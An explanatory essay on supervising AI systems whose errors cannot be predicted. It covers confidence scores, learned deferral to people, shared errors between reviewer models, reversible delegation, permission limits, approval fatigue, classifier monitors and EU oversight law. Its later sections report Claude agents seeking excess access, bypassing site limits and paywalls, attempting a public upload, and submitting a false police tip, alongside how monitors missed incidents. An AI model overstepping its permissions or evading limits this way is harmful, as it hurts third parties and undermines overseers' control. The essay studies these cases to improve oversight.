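If the clerk has time to read 300 entries, the scores need an AUROC of about 0.92. Token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 in Steyvers and colleagues' study, and Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes reached 0.64 to 0.79 on mathematics problems. Scores like these would usefully save the clerk roughly a third of the work at most, but the entries left unread would still be far from safe to ignore.

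If a system is more accurate, weaker confidence scores can be enough. If only 20 of the 1,000 entries are wrong and the clerk can still accept 10 errors, scores with an AUROC of 0.75 let the clerk find the other 10 by reading about 180 entries. But if the clerk can accept only one error, they have to read about 760 with the same scores.

Confident errors make the task harder than one would expect from the AUROC. Suppose 80 of the 100 wrong entries have the lowest scores, while the other 20 are scattered evenly among the right ones. The AUROC is 0.90, and the clerk finds 80 errors by reading 80 entries. To find ten more, the clerk has to read another 460, because the scores don't help locate them. This system is excellent for a use that can tolerate 20 errors, but if only a few are tolerable, the clerk has to read nearly everything. A supervisor should therefore ask how many errors remain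 above the threshold, as well as how well the scores rank answers overall.

To find that out, people have to check some of the answers the system is confident about. If a random sample of 300 contains no errors, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on their error rate at about 1%, until the model or the work changes. Letting the system report its own doubt therefore allows people to test those reports instead of trying to foresee errors. Testing the reports is easier because people can do it with an ordinary random sample.

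## Learned rules for handing cases to a person

A confidence score is enough to decide when a system should abstain, because it can show that the system's answer is probably wrong. Deferral passes the case to a person or another system, so a good deferral rule also has to estimate how likely that person or system is to be right, which the score does not show.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the program's uncertain answer.

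When all errors cost the same, the best rule is to defer case x if

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(system is right | x)

Suppose a clerk's invoices come in three kinds, in equal numbers, and the system defers whenever its chance of being right is below 80%.

| Invoice | System right | Clerk right | 80% threshold | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded print | 60% | 50% | Clerk | System |
| Handwritten | 70% | 95% | Clerk | Clerk |
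| From a supplier the clerk knows well | 90% | 99% | System | Clerk |

The threshold gets 78% of the invoices right and the best rule gets 85%. The clerk working alone would get 81%, so using the system with this threshold is less accurate than leaving every invoice to the clerk.

The best rule sends the clerk two thirds of the invoices, which may take too much of the clerk's time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, account for this by adding a penalty for each deferral. If the penalty for using the clerk's time on an invoice is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the rule should defer only when the clerk's chance of being right is at least 10 percentage points higher than the system's. The system then keeps the familiar supplier's invoices.

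### How a rule learns when to defer

To learn such a rule, developers need past cases with three pieces of information: the case itself, the right answer, and the answer the person gave. Madras and colleagues train the system to minimise the total loss of the system and the person together:

Σ [(1 − s) × system's loss + s × person's loss]

Here s is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it answers. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the method reduces to ordinary abstention. Records of real decisions were hard to obtain, so the researchers tested the method with partly simulated decision-makers.

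This total is hard to minimise directly, because s can only be 0 or 1. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "hand it over" as one more possible answer. Each training example raises the score of the right answer and, if the person got that case right, also raises the score of handing it over. The loss for each example is

−log p(right answer) − m × log p(hand over)

where m is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. They prove that the scores that minimise this loss lead to the best rule. For the handwritten invoices, the scores would settle at about 0.49 for handing over and 0.36 for the system's best answer, so the clerk would get the case.

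Training the system and the rule together also lets the system specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple classifier that can only separate cases with a straight line. The cases fall into two groups, and an expert already handles the larger one perfectly. If the classifier is trained alone, it ends up with a line that suits neither group, but if it is trained with the rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

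Few organisations have suitable records for learning such rules. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, points out that most methods for choosing among several experts assume that the same experts are always available, or that many of them have labelled the same cases. Customers of a chatbot provider usually can't retrain the model, so they need a rule that works with the model as it is.

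### Deferral in cancer and tuberculosis screening

CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, learns when to defer to clinicians without changing the diagnostic AI. It uses only the AI's score for each image. From past cases, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It then defers when the score falls in a range where the clinicians do better. The hospital decides how much a missed disease should count compared with a false alarm.

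Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In England, two people normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared | Human readings per case |
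|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Usual double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

With CoDoC, clinics would have called back 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and readers would have done a third of the work. A different setting raised the share of cancers detected to 71.0%, but correctly cleared only 95.1% of the women without cancer. When tested with readers whose decisions it had not learned from, CoDoC also improved on each reader's results.

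The results for tuberculosis were mixed. In Bangladesh, the researchers used chest X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory test, and combined radiologists' opinions with each of five commercial AI systems. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the systems but did not improve on the two most accurate ones. The researchers then tested whether any rule based only on the AI's score could have helped those two. They let CoDoC train on the test cases, which a fair evaluation wouldn't allow, and defer in up to ten separate score ranges. Even then, it gained almost nothing. A hospital could run this check on its own records before it pays radiologists to review deferred cases, though a rule that also used the X-ray might find cases to defer that can't be identified from the score alone.

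The readers never worked with CoDoC. The researchers combined the AI's scores with decisions that people had already made on an ordinary mix of cases, so the figures depend on people deciding the same way if they saw only the deferred cases.

### Recent tests with experts and language models

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) describe *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* as the first study of learned deferral on real medical images with human annotations, although CoDoC's test had also used radiologists' recorded decisions. Besides letting the AI decide or deferring to a person, their system can defer and show the person the AI's prediction. On chest X-rays, this did better than ordinary deferral, the AI alone, people alone, or people who always saw the prediction. Choosing when to show the prediction probably helps because a wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced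 radiologists. With a language model, the guidance could be text. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mentions a system that defers uncertain cases with a written summary of the reasons for and against a diagnosis.

Whether the person or the model is more likely to be right can change during a case. In *DoC* (2026), a language model and an emergency medical clinician each diagnosed patients from 60 dialogues as they unfolded. After 30% of the dialogue, the model was right in 70.0% of cases and the clinician in 61.7%. By the end, the clinician was more accurate, at 90.0% compared with 80.0% for the model. These differences are only five or six dialogues and come from one clinician, but they suggest that a rule for handing over cases may need to consider how much information has arrived.

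Deferring to someone who is less accurate overall can also improve results. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) combined a small classifier with a language model that was clearly worse at identifying reports of adverse drug events. The classifier tended to miss hedged language, which the language model caught. The rule deferred 7% of cases to the language model, which was right on 89% of them, compared with 83.4% overall. The combination did better than the classifier alone.

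### Predicting another system's success

A separate program can also estimate whether a system will succeed at a task before the system runs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls this program the alt system, and the system that does the task the base system. Unlike a model's own confidence, an alt system can compare several models and predict outcomes other than success, such as whether an answer will break a safety policy. For example, a data-cleaning team could use one to find the cheapest suitable model for each job and reject jobs that no model is likely to get right.

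An alternative system can learn to predict failure from features of the request or from ratings of what the task demands, such as specialised knowledge or many steps of reasoning. Lexin Zhou and colleagues have proposed general scales for such ratings. The scales apply to very different tasks, so they could help predict success on an unfamiliar one, provided the model's failures depend on the demands the scales measure. A probe of the model's activations can serve the same purpose. If either method predicts failure, the request can go to a stronger model or a person.

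Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes were only moderately good at ranking successes above failures, and Kim and Moon's models were unreliable at predicting trouble on unfamiliar tasks even after training.

The accuracy of any such predictor also depends on how stable a model's successes are. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, gave 15 small open models multiple-choice questions under 32 prompt settings, which varied the wording of the instructions, the order of the options, and whether two solved examples came first. For every model, the reliability of a single setting in showing which questions were hard was at most 0.65, so a question's difficulty under one setting would have a correlation of about 0.65 or less with its difficulty under another. A predictor trained on results from one setting would therefore learn many quirks of that setting.

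The format of the examples could greatly affect accuracy. On a set of basic science questions, Llama-3.2-3B got 88.5% right without examples and 67.7% with them. The drop disappeared when the researchers presented the same two examples as earlier turns of a chat. Testing a model under several settings and averaging the results would give a predictor a more stable target. On three of the four tests, averaging over all 32 settings raised reliability to at least 0.91 for nearly every model, excluding those whose reliability under a single setting was very low. The largest of these models had 7 billion parameters, and leading models may be less sensitive to format.

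### A second AI as the reviewer

Instead of predicting failure, a supervisor can have a second model do the same task and send a person the cases where the two disagree. Errors get past this check when both models make the same mistake, which happens on a share of cases equal to

e × q

where e is the first model's error rate and q is the chance that the second model makes the same mistake when the first one does. If the two models' errors are independent, q is no higher than the second model's own error rate. If the models share their misconceptions, q can be much higher.

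*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested models from five companies on 100 multiple-choice questions, in English and in Turkish. Of the 1,000 answers, 977 were right. Five questions were answered wrongly more than once, and all the wrong answers to each were the same. For example, when asked for the smallest human chromosome, five of the ten answers named chromosome 22, as traditional teaching does, instead of chromosome 21. On another question, five answers gave the same wrong figure for a woman's risk of carrying Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a calculation that had to account for her three unaffected sons.

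The researchers conclude that a second model may give limited protection on questions like these, and describe the finding as exploratory. When one model was wrong, an answer from a different model was also wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 2.3% for all answers. Their counts imply that a person who checked only the cases where two models disagreed would read fewer than 4% of the answers and still find about 80% of the first model's errors. About 0.45% of the answers would remain wrong, compared with 0.05% if the models' errors were independent. These figures are rough because most of the shared errors came from two questions.

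People and models can share errors too. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared forecasts by GPT-5 models and by people. The models' errors and the people's errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about real events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong. Byun and Wilder also prove that someone who doesn't know exactly how good an AI's forecasts are can still be sure to benefit from them if the forecasts are at least somewhat informative and the AI's errors aren't positively correlated with their own. If the errors are positively correlated, the benefit is guaranteed only if the AI's forecasts are better or the person is less accurate.

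A less accurate forecaster can therefore give a more useful second opinion. When the researchers told the model to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments, its forecasts became less accurate, but the correlation fell to −0.34. Combining its forecasts with the human ones gave a mean squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0051 when the model was given the ordinary prompt and 0.0052 for human forecasts alone. The gain was small, and this was the only prompt that made the correlation negative on either set of questions.

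The evidence from medical diagnosis is somewhat more encouraging. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) found that five AI systems shared some diagnostic errors but not others. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people often knew the right diagnosis when AI failed, and that adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the result. A supervisor can check whether this holds for their own work by counting how often a proposed reviewer, human or AI, catches the system's known errors. An AI reviewer should answer before seeing the first model's answer, which could mislead it as false answer keys misled Yeadon and colleagues' reviewers.

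### When the person's performance changes

A learned deferral rule relies on people's past performance, but their performance can vary even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of the cases without cancer in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A rule based on their average would defer to them too little in the early morning and too much in the late morning.

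Mou and colleagues trained rules that also consider the time and the person's recent results. They tested one by replaying the real answers of three people who had labelled images. It was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a rule that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Their other tests used simulated experts. When these were based on the same three people, most of the gain came from learning each person's usual pattern, and withholding all feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

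Feedback matters more when someone departs from their usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only on cases it defers. If it has stopped deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

The rule may also change how well people perform. Someone who receives only difficult cases may tire faster and lose the practice that easy cases provide. But if the low-prevalence effect applies, a radiologist whose deferred cases include more cancers may miss a smaller share of them, while raising more false alarms. The tests of CoDoC couldn't detect such effects, because the readers had made their decisions before the rule was applied. In Mou and colleagues' simulations, the expert's accuracy depended only on the time, not on the difficulty or number of cases the expert received.

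Suppose past records show that a clerk gets 90% of difficult invoices right and the system gets 80%, so the learned rule sends them all to the clerk. If the clerk's accuracy drops to 75% when every invoice they receive is difficult, each deferral makes an error more likely, and the old records can't show this. The supervisor can find out by having the system process the deferred invoices too, without showing the clerk its answers, and comparing both sets with the correct answers.

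### When the system changes

A deferral rule is also specific to one version of the system. After an update, the rule may waste people's time by still sending them cases the system now handles well. More seriously, it may leave the system to handle cases it used to get right and now gets wrong. A confidence score of 0.8 may mean something different in the new version.

Simple rules are easier to relearn. CoDoC, for example, has to learn only how the AI's score relates to the two error rates. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved CoDoC to an American screening centre whose patients the AI hadn't seen in training, the AI became less accurate. After retraining on local cases, CoDoC was still more accurate than either the AI or the centre's readers, and it cut the number of human readings by 55%. The researchers report some improvement with as few as 40 local cases. A rule that uses many features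 of each case would usually need more data. The supervisor also has to know that the system has changed, and a chatbot provider may not announce every update.

### Who checks the rule

A deferral rule can be wrong, and so can a program that checks it. As with confidence scores, there is no need for an endless series of checks if someone can compare a random sample of the cases the system kept with the truth.

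People need to check enough cases before the model changes. Suppose the system keeps 500 cases a month and people check a random 50 of them. If they find no errors for six months, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the kept cases are wrong. To show that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, they would need 3,000 checks without an error, which would take five years. If the provider updates the model twice a year, they can establish the 1% limit for each version only around the time it is replaced, and they can't establish the 0.1% limit for any version.

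The correct answers also have to become available. In the English mammogram data, establishing who had cancer took up to 39 months of follow-up, and a hospital might replace its AI in that time. The Bangladeshi patients all had a laboratory test for tuberculosis, but in ordinary use the people the system ruled out wouldn't get one, so the clinic would have to test a random share of them to find out which of those had the disease.

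The regress doesn't end if the only available check is another model, or an expert, with the same misconceptions. A language model that wrongly identifies chromosome 22 as the smallest would mark that answer correct however many answers it checked.

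## Deciding what to delegate when failures cannot be anticipated

A supervisor who can't tell which of a system's outputs will be wrong can still decide which tasks to delegate based on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it.

Suppose an office gives an AI agent two jobs, filing documents and deleting duplicate customer records. The agent does each job 10,000 times a year, saves $2 each time, and makes an error 1% of the time. Most errors cost $50 to fix. But one deletion error in 1,000 permanently destroys records, which costs the office $1 million.

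| Average per year | Filing | Deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of ordinary errors | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of irreversible errors | $0 | $100,000 |
| Result | $15,000 gain | $85,000 loss |

The office should delegate the filing and do the deleting itself, even though the error rates are the same. Its own experience probably won't reveal the difference, because in about nine years out of ten no irreversible error occurs and delegating either job appears to gain $15,000. Spot checks won't help much either. By the 3/n rule, the office would have to check about 300,000 deletions, or 30 years' worth, and find no irreversible errors to be confident that they affect fewer than one deletion in 100,000.

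The office could instead have the agent move duplicates to a folder and empty that folder after 90 days. As long as somebody notices a bad deletion within that time, it costs $50 to reverse. Deleting then becomes as suitable for the agent as filing, even though the agent is no more accurate and its errors are no easier to predict.

### Relying on a system without knowing where it works

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out when someone should rely on an AI if they know how good it is on average but not how good it is at the task in front of them. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between two known points it has to estimate, and it is least reliable in the middle of a long gap. Using it on task x is worth

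U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q

compared with 0 for not using it. Here σ²(x) is the expected squared error on that task, and q is the user's tolerance for error. The tolerance is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch.

The average of σ² over all tasks is 1/(3λ). A user who can't see the gaps should therefore use the AI only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

or, equivalently, if R = 3λq is at least 1.

That average error is twice what a user would expect from the average gap, because a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. Gans compares this to crossing a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. If they can safely accept an average of only 6 metres, they should not cross, even though the average span is below that limit.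 Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge safer, but 80% of the distance is still on the longer spans.

A user who could see the gaps would use the AI only on tasks where σ² is below q, and would always gain something. Gans's formulas give these average gains per task:

| R | User who can't see the gaps | User who can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (doesn't use the AI) | 0.18 |
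| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Knowing where the AI is reliable helps users most at the threshold, where R is 1. Below the threshold, improving the AI a little doesn't help users who can't tell where it fails, because they still won't use it. Well above the threshold, the AI is good enough to use everywhere, so knowing where it is reliable adds little.

The model is theoretical, and its bridge effect depends on tasks arriving evenly along the line. Developers train AI systems heavily on common requests, so ordinary users may meet fewer long gaps than the model implies. Within the model, users can't do much about λ, which depends on the developer, but they can raise q by reducing the harm an error does. Halving that harm doubles q, which raises R as much as doubling the AI's knowledge would.

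### Limiting the harm an error can do

One way to reduce the harm is to restrict what the system is able to do. If an agent can make at most 20 payments a day of at most $500 each, it can't lose more than $10,000 a day, whatever goes wrong. In general,

largest possible loss = largest loss per action × actions per day × days until someone stops it

The error rate doesn't appear in this formula, so the supervisor doesn't need to know it.

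To limit an agent's permissions, someone has to work out what access the job needs and enforce that limit. Agents may try to obtain more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. A stricter limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment that an agent can't act outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

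A limit can also be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. Supervisors should therefore check that a limit works, for example by trying to reach an outside website from the sandbox.

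Making actions reversible lets an agent do more, because people can correct its mistakes afterwards. This requires backups that the agent can't alter, and someone has to notice the error before the backup expires. Disclosures can't be reversed this way. According to Anthropic, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to put the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it, but if the report had gone up, deleting it later wouldn't have undone the disclosure to anyone who had already read it.

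When an action can't be undone, the agent can prepare it and wait for a person to approve it. For example, an agent might draft 50 emails and send none until someone has read them. The reviewer needs enough time and knowledge to refuse, and this approach fails when so many requests arrive that people stop reading them.

Monitoring means watching what an agent does, or searching its records later, and stopping it when something looks wrong. It requires complete records and a fast response, and it can't prevent harm that happens in a single step. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic found three of the four security incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, and the company didn't discover the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review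 the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Supervisors can also favor tasks whose results are easy to check in full. However, checking the result may not reveal what else the agent did. For example, a program can pass all its tests even though the agent deleted somebody's files while writing it. Checking the result is enough only if the agent couldn't have changed anything else, so supervisors often need to limit the agent's permissions as well.

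### What happens when people have to approve every step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command before running it. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove they were careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show how well they spot danger.

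Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and the projects weren't their own, so they had less to lose than a developer at work.

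Anthropic used these results to justify "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught 6 of those 116, so requiring both to approve would have raised detection to 89.6%.

The classifier's advantage also appeared in real use, though the evidence is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and rated harm from 0 (a fully reversible action confined to the user's workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a live database rated 7. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in,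 so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

These are Anthropic's results about its own product, and they compare the classifier with people approving requests in bulk. They don't show that it would do better than an engineer with one important decision to make that day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of deliberately harmful actions before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

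### How developers supervise agents in practice

Many developers have stopped approving every step. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let certain shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models through its public API. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that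 they interrupt when something seems unusual.

Experienced users therefore seem to rely less on approving each action and more on watching the work and stepping in. This may be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't measure how many harmful actions they caught. Interruptions may also be more common because experienced users give the agent harder work. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

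Watching also becomes less practical as agents work for longer. The median turn, meaning the time Claude works before it stops, was about 45 seconds, which a developer can easily watch. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Someone who starts a 45-minute task will probably do something else in the meantime, so they need to limit the agent's permissions before leaving.

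### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several improper actions Claude had taken on real websites. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on the pages it could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

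In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about a murder, it submitted a made-up sighting of someone near the scene through a form that Philadelphia police use to collect tips about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

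A list of forbidden actions can only rule out failures its writers anticipate. Anthropic could instead have allowed only certain actions, such as reading pages and following links, and enforced this in software. That would have prevented the false tip even if nobody had anticipated it, but the test could then have covered fewer kinds of task.

Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its own records 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Their system had marked the tip as spam and nobody had investigated it, so a filter unrelated to the test prevented further harm. If a failure went unnoticed for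 72 days, the payment agent in the earlier example could lose $720,000 despite its daily limit.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, the company plans to keep this restriction until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The restriction is reasonable because monitoring that takes ten weeks can't stop a form from reaching the police. But it may make the tests less informative, since an agent may behave differently on real websites than on copies of them.

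### Legal requirements for human oversight

Some laws require a person to oversee an AI system whether or not that person can anticipate its failures. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

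- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

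Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. An organisation counting on the later dates should confirm that they are in force for its kind of system.

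Overseers can meet some of these requirements without foreseeing individual errors. They can learn a system's error rate and known weaknesses, and they can press a stop button. Deciding when to override an output is much harder, because they must recognise that this particular output is wrong. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

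Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight anyway makes a faulty system seem safe enough to use. It can also shift the blame for errors from the agency and the vendor to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

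Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then let the public review its case. An agency could produce some of this evidence by planting errors and measuring how many its overseers catch. If they caught only 13.6%, like the testers in the coding study, the agency would have a strong reason to limit what the system could do instead of relying on overseers to catch its errors.

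A defender of oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit needs a person who can explain the decision, take responsibility for it and change it. EU data protection law gives people the right to human intervention, and to contest the outcome, when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. Letting people contest decisions can also help to find errors. A caseworker may have no reason to doubt an incorrect record that an applicant earns $4,000 a month, but the applicant would know it was wrong.

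That is a good reason to keep a person involved, but in a different job from the one Green criticises. Someone who hears appeals needs time, access to the facts and the authority to reverse a decision, but doesn't have to guess which of 1,000 outputs is wrong. Appeals will still miss some errors, because people rarely appeal against errors in their favour and can't contest a decision they never hear about. They may also come too late, since a family whose benefit was wrongly stopped may have lost its home by the time the agency repays the money.
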